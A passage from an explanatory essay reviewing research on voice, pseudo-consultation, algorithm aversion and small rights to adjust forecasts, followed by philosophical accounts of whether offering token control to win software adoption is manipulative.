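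The leader's confidence also seems to matter. *When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?* reports two laboratory experiments in which people reacted worse to speaking after the decision than before it, but only when the leader was confident. Perhaps speaking late seems less pointless when a hesitant leader might still change her mind. This is only a guess, but it would fit the evidence that people keep hoping.

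People may benefit from a chance to speak even if they don't use it. In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory study of 100 undergraduates, having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but whether they spoke did not. Similarly, the stop button in the noise experiments helped people who never pressed it. An organisation therefore can't judge a consultation by the number of replies, since people who stay silent may still value the invitation.

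### A survey after a disappointing pay rise

Most of this evidence comes from students who would never see the decision-maker again, but *More Money, More Problems?* (Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham, 2017) studied workers at an Indian clothing manufacturer. More of them quit after a scheduled pay rise, especially those whose expectations were furthest from the rise they got. Just after the rise, the researchers gave a randomly chosen group a survey about their job conditions, supervisors and overall satisfaction. The survey nearly eliminated the increase in quitting.

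The experiment is some of the best evidence that voice can help after a decision, because the workers spoke too late to affect that pay rise and the researchers measured what people did rather than how fair they said it was. But it doesn't fully separate the effect of voice from the hope of influence. A worker who complained about her supervisor could reasonably hope that the firm would act, and might have stayed to find out. If nothing improved, the same survey could work less well after the next pay rise.

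The benefit of voice also depends on whether people think they are entitled to it. *Culture and Procedural Justice* (Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues, 2001) compared cultures by *power distance*, the degree to which people accept that those at the top decide without asking those below. In the first study, 136 business students in the United States and 118 students in China imagined working for a company in upheaval. One group learned that their new manager consulted staff repeatedly before deciding, another learned that the manager simply announced decisions, and a third learned nothing about the manager's style.

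The Chinese students accepted power distance more, scoring 2.71 on a five-point scale against 1.80 for the Americans. As the researchers had predicted, being left out reduced the Americans' commitment to the company more than the Chinese students'. Two more studies, which included participants from Germany, Mexico and Hong Kong, found the same pattern. A fourth found it within a single culture, where the effect extended to job performance.

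So people object to not being consulted mainly where they expect to be. A manager there who doesn't want advice has the most reason to ask for it anyway, because openly deciding alone would offend them.

### When people see that nobody listened

Robert Folger's *Distributive and procedural justice* (1977) examined how voice and improving rewards together affect people's sense of inequity. In experiments he and three colleagues published two years later, people who could say how they thought rewards should be divided were generally more content with a poor share than people who couldn't. But they could become less content than people without a say when they learned that a peer also thought the division was unfair. Psychologists call this reversal, in which speaking in vain can feel worse than never having spoken, the *frustration effect*.

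The peer's opinion may matter because someone whose request fails can otherwise tell herself that the decision-maker listened and had good reasons to disagree. That is harder to believe once the peer has looked at the same facts and taken her side.

Researchers have long regarded such reversals as rare, and some of the evidence for them was faulty. In *Elaborating Procedural Fairness*, Folger, Cropanzano and colleagues (1996) reviewed findings that seemed to count against voice in settling disputes. They concluded that some came from comparing procedures that differed in more than the amount of voice. They corrected this in three studies and found that people preferred the procedures with the most voice. This supports voice in general but doesn't rule out the frustration effect, because people can prefer the procedure that gives them the most say and still resent it if they find out that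 nobody listened.

Folger (1987), in *Distributive and Procedural Justice in the Workplace*, proposes that to feel resentment, people must imagine a better outcome they could have had and believe that somebody's improper conduct kept them from it. He illustrates the first condition with a story by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about two passengers who share a ride to the airport and arrive half an hour late. One has missed his flight by 30 minutes, while the other learns that his was delayed and left only five minutes ago. Of the people who heard the story, 96 percent thought the second man would be more upset, although both had missed their flights. If their driver had taken a wrong turn, the second man would have cause for resentment and not just regret.

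Folger and his colleagues studied people who lost a competition that used an unjustified scoring procedure. Some learned that they would have won under fair scoring, and others that they would have lost anyway. The first group was significantly more resentful, even though the procedure was equally unfair to both.

Applied to voice, the theory predicts that a sham consultation will most anger people with strong cases. Suppose a manager asks for proposals and throws them all away. An employee whose idea would probably have won can picture exactly what she lost through the manager's conduct, whereas one whose idea was hopeless has lost little. The people with strong cases are also the ones whose advice an organisation most needs.

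### Managers who ask but do not listen

Workplace researchers use the term *pseudo voice* for the practice of inviting employees' opinions with no intention of considering them. Examples include a suggestion box whose contents nobody reads and a staff survey from which management uses only the answers it likes. Managers may do this because the organisation demands consultation, or because employees cooperate more when consulted. The practice can succeed as long as employees don't notice it.

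The main quantitative evidence comes from a survey at a Dutch healthcare organisation, published in 2012. Of the 325 employees invited, 137 replied. On seven-point scales, they rated their opportunities for voice, how much their manager disregarded their input, how often they spoke up and how much conflict there was in their team. The researchers inferred pseudo voice from the combination of high opportunity and high disregard, rather than asking about it directly.

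Employees who had more opportunity to give their views spoke up more, but this link was weaker among those who felt disregarded. The estimated effect of opportunity was 0.30 at an average level of disregard and fell by 0.21 with each extra point of disregard. Employees who spoke up less also reported more conflict in their teams. The researchers suggest that people who can't influence their manager take out their frustration on colleagues, who are safer targets.

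The researchers conclude that voice does harm when employees think their input is disregarded, but their results mostly show a benefit that shrinks as perceived disregard rises. If they measured disregard relative to its average, as is usual in this kind of analysis, the benefit reaches zero at a disregard rating of about 3.5. The average rating was 2.08, with a standard deviation of 0.76, so very few employees can have felt disregarded enough for voice to do harm, and the estimated reversal depends on extrapolating beyond most of the data.

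The direction of causation is also uncertain, because everyone answered all the questions at the same time. Employees who rarely speak up may conclude that their manager ignores them, and people in a quarrelsome team may keep quiet to avoid another argument. One "voice opportunity" item asked whether employees had a chance to influence decisions, so the scale partly measured influence.

Fourteen managers answered some of the same questions and rated their own disregard at 2.50 on average, higher than the employees did. The researchers infer that employees were deceived more often than they realised. That is possible, but a manager who admits to setting aside a suggestion may have considered it carefully first. The sample was also small, and the difference was only just statistically significant.

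### Appeals against automated decisions

Online platforms and lenders now let people contest decisions made by software. On the relational account, an appeal should help less if nobody reads it, because a program that just files a comment away shows its writer no respect.

Experiments on appeals have had conflicting results so far. In a large online study published in 2020 as *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several ways of appealing against a social media platform's moderation decisions. None made the automated decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal, and none made people feel more in control. Many people used their appeal to object to automated moderation itself, or to the platform's inconsistency, which a form for reviewing one decision can't address.

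In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 participants to judge a scenario in which an algorithm decided on loans. Participants considered the procedure fairer when applicants could contest the decision, but adding human oversight had no detectable effect.

The results may differ because people judging a loan scenario have no history with the lender, whereas social media users may already have given up on appeals. Neither experiment appears to have compared an appeal that can change a decision with one that can't, so they don't show whether a comment box would help if the comments had no effect. Researchers could repeat the 1990 goal-setting experiment with an algorithm in place of the experimenter, and tell some participants plainly that their comments won't change anything.

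### Sincerity, honesty and repetition

Bies's *Beyond 'Voice'* surveyed 102 employed people, who rated procedures as fairer when they had a say, when the decision-maker justified the decision and when the decision-maker seemed sincere. The survey can't show which of these caused the higher ratings, since people who like a decision may also be more likely to believe the person who made it.

Menke's experiment gives better evidence of cause. He had 104 students react to a simulated performance appraisal, varying how respectfully the person in charge behaved and how much influence the employee's comments had. Respect and influence each made the procedure seem fairer. A respectful hearing can therefore make a procedure seem fairer to people who can't change the result, but they still have reason to want influence.

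An organization can honestly ask for people's views after it has made a decision. An employer who says "we have decided, but we want to know how this affects you" makes no false promise, whereas one who has secretly decided and asks for proposals does. The two meetings may look identical to an observer, but employees at the second could later find out they were misled. Honesty can also make people's comments more useful. A hospital that has decided to close a ward could say so, then ask staff and patients about the transport arrangements, which it can still change.

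Telling people that the decision is final may reduce the benefit of being heard, because it takes away the hope that makes voice attractive. None of these experiments measured that loss by telling one group the truth, misleading another and then revealing the deception. Under Folger's theory, honesty should at least protect against resentment, since people who know that the decision was final have less reason to imagine that their comments could have changed it.

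A false promise to listen becomes riskier each time someone repeats it. Folger argues that people judge a procedure by the results it usually produces, so a single refusal gives them little evidence. Suppose a manager who really listened would adopt one suggestion in ten. That manager would still refuse 20 in a row about 12 percent of the time, so an employee could put 20 refusals down to bad luck. The chance of 50 refusals in a row is only about 0.5 percent. One employee might need years to make 50 suggestions, but 50 colleagues who had each made one could find out by comparing their results.

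Employees can have the same suspicion about a sincere manager if she never says what happened to their suggestions, because they can't tell a rejected idea from an unread one. She needs to report which suggestions she used and why she rejected the others. A manager who ignores the suggestions would have to invent those reasons, and employees could check them against what she does next.

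## Does a very small right to adjust make people accept an algorithm?

Companies and others who want people to rely on software can let them change its output slightly, which gives them more control than a chance to comment but less than a veto. In forecasting experiments, this has usually made people much more willing to use a model. In one experiment, about as many people chose to use the model when they could adjust each forecast by up to two points as when they could adjust it by up to ten.

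In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) traced algorithm aversion to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. People may avoid the algorithm even after seeing it beat a human forecaster. A company can't solve this by waiting for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict outcomes such as exam results or sales.

### The first experiment

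Dietvorst and colleagues later suggested that people might put up with a model's errors if they could correct some of them. They first tested this on the maths-test forecasts in a university laboratory, where 288 people could earn a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. Everyone knew that the model was off by 17.5 points on average. In three of the four groups, participants decided in advance whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for all 20 students.

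Only 32 percent of people who had to take the model's forecasts unchanged chose the model. The share was 76 percent among people who could move each forecast by up to ten points, and 73 percent among people who could replace ten of the 20 forecasts with any number they liked. In an earlier manuscript, Dietvorst and colleagues report that people who could replace ten forecasts replaced 8.54 on average, and that only 39 percent replaced all ten.

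These rights were not very small. A ten-point adjustment is 57 percent of the model's average error, so someone who adjusted in the right direction could remove more than half of a typical mistake. It isn't surprising that people prefer a model they can correct that much.

### Ten points, five points or two

In the second experiment, the researchers reduced the limit. They recruited 816 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and assigned them at random to a limit of ten, five or two points, or to no adjustment at all. Without adjustment, 47 percent chose the model. With the three limits, the shares were 71, 71 and 68 percent. (The earlier manuscript has four studies and calls this one Study 3, while the published paper has three and calls it Study 2.)

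Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome but not necessarily more of it. With only about 200 people in each group, though, the study could have missed a moderate effect of the limit's size. By a rough calculation, shrinking the limit from ten points to two could have reduced the share of people who used the algorithm by anywhere from 0 to 12 percentage points. Compared with no right to adjust, the two-point right raised that share by 21 percentage points, give or take nine.

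### What the two-point right was worth

Suppose the model puts a student at the 60th percentile and her true rank is 78, an error of 18 points. Moving the forecast to 62 reduces the error to 16, and moving it to 58 raises it to 20. Since no permitted move can change the error on one student by more than two points, the average error over 20 students can't change by more than two points either. If the model's average error is its usual 17.5, a participant's average error must fall between 15.5 and 19.5.

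The bonus in this experiment was 50 cents for an average error of up to five points, and ten cents less for each further five points. Average errors of 15.5, 17.5 and 19.5 points all earned 20 cents, so if a participant's model performed exactly as advertised, the right to adjust could not increase her bonus.

The model did better on some sets of students than on others. If its error on a participant's 20 students was 16 points, perfect adjustments would have reduced the error to 14 and raised the bonus to 30 cents. But the bonus changed by only ten cents for every five points of error, so adjusting could not raise or lower anyone's bonus by more than ten cents.

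Even that gain required very good judgement. If people allowed to adjust by up to two points had chosen the correct direction six times out of ten, their average move of 1.33 points would have reduced their average error by only about 1.33 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.27 points.

Using the model at all reduced errors much more than adjusting it by two points could. In a third experiment by the same researchers, people who relied on their own forecasts missed by 24.50 points on average, compared with 18.20 for people who used the model unchanged. Participants chose their own method, so the comparison is imperfect, but the gap is about three times the most that two-point adjustments could achieve. In the first two experiments, which randomly assigned who could adjust the model, the groups with that right made smaller errors and earned more than the group without it, because more of them used the model.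 Nearly all of the two-point group's gain must have come from using the model rather than from adjusting it.

### Why so little may be enough

A wish to correct errors explains the effect of a ten-point limit better than that of a two-point limit, because a two-point adjustment corrects little of a 17-point error. People moved the forecasts by an average of 5.00 points when allowed ten, 2.61 when allowed five and 1.33 when allowed two. The last figure is odd because, given the 5.00 average, one would expect people allowed only two points to use the full two almost every time.

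For comparison, someone who chose at random among the permitted whole-number adjustments, including no adjustment, would move the forecast by an average of 5.24, 2.73 and 1.20 points under the three limits. Participants may have had a reason for every adjustment, but they seem to have judged whether a correction was large by comparing it with the limit. If so, an allowance of two points can feel generous to someone who doesn't compare it with the model's error.

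Some people who couldn't change the model's estimates may also have foreseen that they would still have to enter forecasts that wouldn't count, and rejected the model to avoid the pointless work. The wording differed between groups too. This group could choose to use "only" the model's estimates, while the others could use the estimates and adjust them "if need be", which hints that adjusting might help.

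A right to adjust also makes people more willing to accept another person's forecasts. In a supplementary experiment with 2,014 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants a model's forecasts and others the forecasts of an earlier participant. Letting participants move the forecasts by up to five points raised the share who chose the model's from 46 to 69 percent, and the share who chose the other person's from 21 to 41 percent. People may dislike committing in advance to any judgement but their own, and a right to adjust may make that commitment easier to accept.

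### After people have seen the errors

In both main experiments, people chose whether to use the model before making any forecasts. A company also needs them to keep using it after it has made mistakes, when aversion is strongest. Dietvorst and colleagues examined this in the third experiment, in which 818 people made two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, the researchers assigned people to use the model's forecasts unchanged, to adjust them by up to ten points or to adjust them freely.

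People who could adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process, and those with the ten-point limit were about as satisfied as those with complete freedom. Boredom may explain part of the difference, because people who couldn't adjust the forecasts only looked at them.

Participants then learned their average error and chose a method for the second round. Of those who had worked under the ten-point limit, 53 percent chose it again, almost the same as the 51 percent of people with complete freedom who kept it. Of the people who had been able to adjust, 30 percent chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12 percent of those who hadn't been able to. Having some control may have made people trust the model more. But those without control had made no forecasts of their own, so they had no feedback on how well they forecast, and some may just have wanted a turn at adjusting.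 The researchers didn't repeat this experiment with a two-point limit, so it can't show whether people stay content with such a small right.

### Replications

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the comparison with a new task and a plan registered in advance. Their 280 participants used the weather and the time of day to predict how many bikes people would rent in a given hour. Demand averaged 190 bikes, and the model's forecasts were off by about 80. When people couldn't change the forecasts, 51 percent chose the model, compared with 74 percent when they could move each forecast by up to 50 bikes. Showing participants graphs of how the model worked made no clear difference. Of those who saw the graphs, 64 percent chose the model, compared with 60 percent of the others.

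The right to adjust again made participants more accurate. They missed by 110 bikes on average instead of 128. People who could adjust freely missed by 100, still worse than the model alone. But a limit of 50 bikes is 63 percent of the model's average error, so this experiment confirms the effect of a generous limit and doesn't test a very small one.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) only partly confirmed that a right to adjust makes people more willing to use a model. They also warn of problems reproducing the earlier findings. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk and a similar site, Prolific. The effect may depend on who takes part, though Bohlen and colleagues also recruited through Prolific and found it clearly.

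Cheng and Chouldechova also tested whether giving people a say earlier, while developers are building the model, makes them less averse to it. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* calls this *process control* and distinguishes it from *outcome control*, the ability to appeal or modify the model's predictions. Letting people choose which algorithm to train reduced their aversion, but letting them change the model's inputs did not. Giving people both kinds of control reduced aversion no more than giving them one.

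Letting people choose an algorithm can give them real control. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), people don't always pick the best forecasting model, but they are often good at avoiding the worst. Having a choice can also make them more satisfied and less inclined to adjust the forecasts afterwards.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found a much smaller effect. They asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict students' maths ranks, but offered them a different choice, between forecasts from the model and equally accurate forecasts from another person. People who had to accept the forecasts unchanged chose the model 66 percent of the time. The share was 7 percentage points higher among those who could change the forecasts without limit.

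An effect this small is consistent with the supplementary experiment. Everyone in the second group could adjust forecasts from either source, and if a right to adjust makes human and algorithmic forecasts more attractive by the same amount, it should hardly affect the choice between them. The 7 points are also less certain than the reported significance test suggests, because the test appears to treat each person's four choices as independent, although some people chose the model every time. Unlike the other group, people who could adjust also knew that 40 percent of the time they would get the source they had not chosen.

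The right to adjust didn't help these participants. They changed 63 percent of the forecasts, and their average error was 18.0 points, compared with 17.4 in the group that couldn't change anything.

| Experiment | Alternative to the model | Largest change allowed | Limit as a share of the model's average error | Chose the model: without → with the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first | Own forecasts | 10 points | 57% | 32% → 76% |
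| Same, second | Own forecasts | 10 points | 57% | 47% → 71% |
| Same, second | Own forecasts | 5 points | 29% | 47% → 71% |
| Same, second | Own forecasts | 2 points | 11% | 47% → 68% |
| Same, supplementary | Own forecasts | 5 points | 29% | 46% → 69% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | Own forecasts | 50 bikes | 63% | 51% → 74% |
| Sele and Chugunova | Another person's forecasts | No limit | – | 66% → 73% |

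Only one row involves a limit as small as two points. Dietvorst and colleagues report in their supplement that people also cared little about how many of the forecasts they could change. An independent team could check the two-point result cheaply by repeating the second experiment with more people and a wider range of limits.

### A limit of zero, or a hidden one

The two-point right was a token control, because people's adjustments counted towards their pay. A placebo version would accept the adjustments and then ignore them.

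The group that could change nothing knew this, and in effect had a limit of zero. Raising the limit from zero to two points increased the share of people who used the algorithm by 21 percentage points, and raising it from two to ten added only three more. Dietvorst and colleagues tested no limit between zero and two, and they acknowledge that a one-point limit might attract fewer people. Testing a limit of a tenth of a point would show whether people respond to the size of the right to adjust or only to having one.

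Dietvorst and colleagues, Bohlen and colleagues, and Sele and Chugunova all told participants truthfully what they could change, so none tested a hidden limit. When people chose in the two main experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, they had only a description of the right to adjust. This suggests that a false description would have attracted just as many people at first, if they believed it.

Participants who saw only their average error and bonus would also have struggled to tell whether the software had used their adjustments. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, its average error over 20 students varies by about three points by chance. That variation would hide the quarter of a point that a fairly good forecaster might gain from two-point adjustments. To detect the deception, participants would have had to compare the numbers they entered with the numbers the software recorded.

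### Outside the laboratory

Dietvorst and colleagues note that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative. Professionals may have reasons to override an algorithm that don't apply to anonymous volunteers. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) uses a mathematical model to show how a worker who wants to look skilled might override an algorithm that is more accurate than he is. Skilled workers disagree with the algorithm more often, so disagreement can look like a sign of skill. A two-point change might be too small to impress an employer, and a token right to adjust would then do less to persuade such a worker than it did to persuade online volunteers.

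The same paper cites a study of judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, which found that 90 percent of them did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendation. The judges had real discretion, so the finding doesn't show whether a small right to adjust would make them accept the algorithm. But it suggests why a court or company might want to keep the right small, since a tight limit also restricts how much people can worsen the algorithm's decisions.

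People who are free to reject an algorithm's advice won't necessarily accept it when it is correct. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and people at the United States Military Academy identified aeroplanes with the help of advice they could reject. Both groups rejected correct advice at a rate of about 45 percent, which the researchers counted as algorithm aversion. A right to adjust a model's forecasts may make people more willing to use the model for 20 forecasts without making them more likely to accept its advice in a particular case.

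A very small right to adjust may also work badly for experts who have information the model lacks. A sales forecaster who hears that a major customer is about to leave may need to cut the forecast by a third. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments sometimes improve accuracy in such cases, and that a tight limit might then do harm. The forecaster would notice how little control she had the first time she needed more. Participants in the student and bike experiments never faced this situation, because they had no information that the model lacked.

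## Is it manipulative to offer slight control to win adoption?

A company could let people adjust its forecasts by up to two points only because this makes them more willing to use the forecasts. If it states the limit truthfully, as Dietvorst and colleagues did, it hasn't lied. Whether it has still manipulated people depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

Three cases illustrate the disagreement. One company wants its sales staff to accept a forecasting program, so it gives them a "Correct this forecast" button that does nothing. A social network wants people to accept a new feed, so it adds a popularity slider that only shuffles the posts. Another company lets its staff adjust each forecast by up to two points and tells them about the limit. The button and the slider are placebo controls, while the two-point adjustment is a token control.

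### What counts as manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Someone who doesn't know about an influence can't weigh it as she would any other consideration, so the decision is less her own.

The fake button fits this definition because the salesperson doesn't know that it does nothing. The shuffling slider also fits, and is harder to see through. The hiding has to be deliberate, so a crosswalk button that stopped working through neglect doesn't count.

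Salespeople can see the two-point limit, but they may not know its purpose. Defenders of the hidden-influence view don't expect people to know every psychological mechanism at work on them. A smoker who sees a frightening picture on a cigarette packet can guess roughly why it is there, so the influence doesn't count as hidden. Salespeople might assume that the company lets them adjust forecasts to correct mistakes. If the real purpose is to make them accept the program, part of the influence is hidden.

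Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation can happen in the open. He borrows the example of an employee who openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that she will lose a promotion. He also objects that the view that manipulation must be hidden makes it depend on whether the target sees through it. On this view, if two salespeople press the same fake button and only one realises that it does nothing, the company has manipulated only the other, although it treated them alike. The view may also encourage governments to teach people to spot fakes instead of stopping those who install them.

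Other philosophers focus on what manipulation does to a person's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes Robert Noggle's 1996 proposal that to manipulate people is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if someone concentrates too much on something that matters little to the choice. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls Noggle's account the most influential but rejects it.

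On Noggle's account, a company that installs a fake button acts manipulatively even if the button fools nobody, because the attempt is enough. The two-point right creates no obvious false belief, but if the company hopes staff will give the right more weight than the company itself thinks it deserves, it is trying to misdirect their attention. Anne Barnhill's account covers only failings that typically, or in the case at hand, work against the person's interests. A company with an accurate program might cite this limit in its defence, though overrating trivial features is rarely good for people in general.

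Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), he describes manipulation as not respecting this capacity. He thinks manipulation comes in degrees and often leaves people with a justified sense of betrayal. Staff who discovered their button had never done anything would have good reason to feel betrayed.

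The forecasting experiment with the two-point limit did fairly well by this standard. Participants knew both the limit and the model's average error, so they could work out how little they could correct. But Sunstein warns that a seller can make a real feature seem far more important than it is by drawing attention to it. One case he raises is a company that promotes an expensive credit card by its low introductory rate. Advertising the two-point right with the words "You stay in control" would be similar.

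Klenk's own account is the strictest on the two-point right. He proposes that someone manipulates people by trying to get them to do something without caring whether the chosen method shows them their reasons for doing it. He originally called such influence "careless", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) he prefers "indifferent" because manipulators often plan with great care.

The best reason to use a forecasting program is its accuracy, and a right to adjust the forecasts isn't evidence of that. If the company offered the right only because it increased adoption, it acted manipulatively, even though it disclosed the limit. If it offered the same right so that staff could add late news, it may have done nothing manipulative, because the right wasn't meant to persuade them.

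On Klenk's account, a design can be manipulative even if nobody intends harm. A company might let software test many limits on users' control and keep the one that attracts the most users. Klenk would look at the design's function, as he does with video recommendations that a system selects to keep people watching.

| Account | Fake button | Shuffling slider | Disclosed two-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
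| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Manipulative if the company means to fool people and succeeds | Same, and harder to discover | Not manipulative, unless people misjudge its purpose |
| Corrupted reasoning (Noggle) | Manipulative, even if nobody believes it | Same | Manipulative if the company wants people to overrate the right |
| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Manipulative | Manipulative | A matter of degree, depending on how the company presents it |
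| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative if the company chose it only to raise adoption |

The accounts agree about deliberate fakes but disagree about the two-point right. Klenk's answer risks calling too much manipulative, as he acknowledges, since companies choose many ordinary product features only because they sell. But he treats manipulation as a neutral term and suspects that it is often permissible, as when parents steer small children. The two-point right may therefore not be wrong even if it is manipulative.

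### The case for the offer

In the forecasting experiments, offering slight control overcame a reluctance that was costing people money. A tight limit on changes can also have an honest purpose, because people who change forecasts freely often make them worse.

Sunstein's reasoning supports this defence. He sees the norm against manipulation partly as a rule of thumb, based on the idea that people usually know their own interests best. The rule can fail when the manipulator is well informed and wants to help. A smoker who is desperate to quit might benefit greatly if someone manipulated her into quitting. A company that has tested its program is well informed, but its wish to help is harder to verify when it profits from every sale.

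People may also value a small say for its own sake. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, suggest that some people want to choose even when they know they might choose badly. They cite research in which people would pay to make their own choices. Planning can be part of the fun of a holiday, and some drivers enjoy finding their own way even if it takes a few minutes longer. If salespeople feel this way about forecasts, the two-point right gives them something they want, whether or not it improves accuracy. Other people find choosing stressful and are glad to leave it to an algorithm.

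Another defence is that people would approve of the design if they knew about it. In 2013, Eytan Adar, Desney Tan and Jaime Teevan applied this kind of argument to outright deception, describing "benevolent deception" as deception that aims to benefit the user as well as the developer. One of their examples is a 1960s telephone exchange that sometimes connected callers to a wrong number when it failed. The callers assumed they had misdialled and tried again.

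Hsu and colleagues emphasise whether the user wants the deception, which is a stricter test than whether she benefits. Some callers would surely have preferred an honest error tone, but game players might endorse fake power-ups because they want to have fun. Hsu and colleagues also imagine a platform that falsely tells someone who has been scrolling through bad news for hours that there is nothing new to see. She might approve of this for the sake of her health. But the platform could ask her in advance whether she would like it to stop her after an hour, instead of guessing that she would approve.

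Defenders can also point out that a forecasting program must have some rule about changes, even if it allows none, so it may as well have the rule people like best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument about nudges, small changes in how someone presents a choice, with the example of a man on a crowded train on his way to a job interview. He can't help bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to push a rival candidate out of the door. Similarly, a company has to set some limit on changes, but it is still responsible for its reasons for choosing a particular one.

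### What doctors may do with placebos

Doctors have argued about benevolent deception for much longer than designers have. According to Hsu and colleagues, the American Medical Association's guidelines prohibit placebo treatment without the patient's informed consent. But the association accepts that a patient may consent without knowing which treatment is the placebo or exactly when she will get it. A game company could similarly tell players at the start that some power-ups do nothing.

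The public is more lenient. In a 2013 survey that Hsu and colleagues cite, 76 percent of participants accepted a placebo if the doctor was certain it would help, while about 21 percent thought placebos were never acceptable. But few designers can be certain that a fake setting will help each user.

Doctors can also tell patients when a treatment is a placebo. Hsu and colleagues report that these "open-label" placebos still have medical benefits, which weakens the excuse that deception is necessary. Many doctors have been less open. The Prindle Institute's *The White Lies of Everyday Placebos* (2016) cites a 2008 study in which about half of American internists and rheumatologists recommended placebo treatments. They typically gave patients vitamins or other harmless products and described them as potentially beneficial. The institute notes that these patients had at least some part in the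 decision, whereas people who press everyday placebo buttons have none.

The disclosed two-point limit is more like the vitamins than an open placebo, because the company accurately describes the right to adjust but doesn't say why it offers it. The timing also differs. A patient has usually agreed to treatment before she takes a placebo, while the right to adjust is what persuades staff to accept the program.

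### What people agree to

The timing matters because people's agreement may later be used to defend the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people, particularly in medical ethics, think manipulation undermines the validity of consent. Suppose employees let software score their work because they can move each score by two points out of 100, but the software is typically wrong by 17 points. They can correct very little, yet the employer can now say that they accepted the system and helped decide the results. An employee who objects later may seem to be going back on her word.

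Even if the offer doesn't say so, employees may reasonably infer that adjusting by two points makes a difference, because people rarely draw attention to a feature they consider useless. In the forecasting experiments, participants seemed to judge their corrections against the limit rather than against the model's error, which is consistent with this mistake. But the published results don't include how much participants expected their adjustments to help, so they may have understood how little their adjustments could do and liked being able to make them anyway.

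The designer knows more than the users do. Suppose she tests limits of ten, five and two points on users' changes and finds that each attracts about the same number of users. She picks two because it leaves the program's output almost unchanged. The users accept it because they think it lets them change something. Even if every sentence on the screen is true, the offer then depends on a misunderstanding that she could easily correct. She may have a good reason, since larger changes can make forecasts worse, but in that case she can tell the users.

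A company with a poor forecasting model could make the same offer. Being allowed to adjust forecasts is not evidence that they are good, and it might make people just as willing to accept bad ones. The original experiments don't show whether it would, because the researchers described the model's accuracy honestly and the model was better than the average participant.

Susser and colleagues would not accept good results as a complete defence. They agree that online manipulation can cost people money, but think the deeper harm is to autonomy. On that view, a company can wrong someone even if it improves their forecasts.

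### Would the offer work if the company stated its purpose?

The *publicity criterion* is a test of whether an influence is legitimate. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who coined the term "nudge", took a version from the philosopher John Rawls. Under this version, a government should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. Under a stricter version, the influence must still work on people who know its purpose while they are deciding.

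The fake button fails both versions. The company could hardly defend it to the staff, and a label saying "This button does nothing" would remove the reason to press it. Open-label placebos suggest that a button people know is fake might still have some effect, but the slider experiments showed no clear sign that clicking alone pleases people.

The slider is misleading because of its label. If the social network replaced the slider with a "Shuffle" button, users could get the same variety without believing anything false.

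An honest notice about the two-point right might read: "You can change each forecast by up to two points. This will hardly affect accuracy. We offer it because people who can make changes are more willing to use the program." A company with a good program could defend that in public. Whether the offer would still attract people is unknown. George Loewenstein and colleagues found in 2015 that a preselected answer on a form about end-of-life care still influenced people after the researchers had told them about it. That finding may not apply here, because leaving an answer as it is takes no effort, while a right to adjust may lose its appeal once people hear that it hardly matters.

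Under the strict version, some influence that most people accept would also be wrong. Sunstein mentions police officers who manipulate a kidnapper, which wouldn't work if they explained their purpose to him. A company could also technically meet the criterion with a notice that nobody reads. The criterion is more useful as a reason to ask for a justification than as proof that someone has done wrong.

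An experiment could measure how much of the offer's appeal depends on what people don't know. Researchers could repeat the forecasting task with four groups. One group would be unable to adjust the forecasts, and the other three could adjust them by up to two points. Of those three, one would be told nothing more, one would read that adjusting hardly affects accuracy, and one would read the full notice, including the company's purpose.

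If people who read the full notice still chose the model about as often as in the original experiment (68 percent), the defenders would have good evidence that people value having a small say for its own sake. A fall to 47 percent, the share who chose the model when they could not adjust it, would suggest that the offer depends on a misunderstanding, or that people dislike being the target of persuasion. The group that read only about accuracy would help distinguish these explanations. With about 360 people in each group, the experiment would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 68 to 58 percent.

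The researchers could ask participants beforehand how much they expect their changes to help, which would show whether they infer too much from the offer of control. Afterwards, the researchers could explain the design to participants who had seen no notice and let them change their choice, to test whether they endorse the design once told. Adding a poor model would show whether offering control also increases adoption of bad forecasts.

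Klenk would need different evidence, because he asks why the company chose the limit. Design documents or the measures the company used to compare different limits might show this. If the company recorded how many people signed up but never checked how their adjustments affected accuracy, it probably wasn't trying to help them correct mistakes.

### What the law forbids

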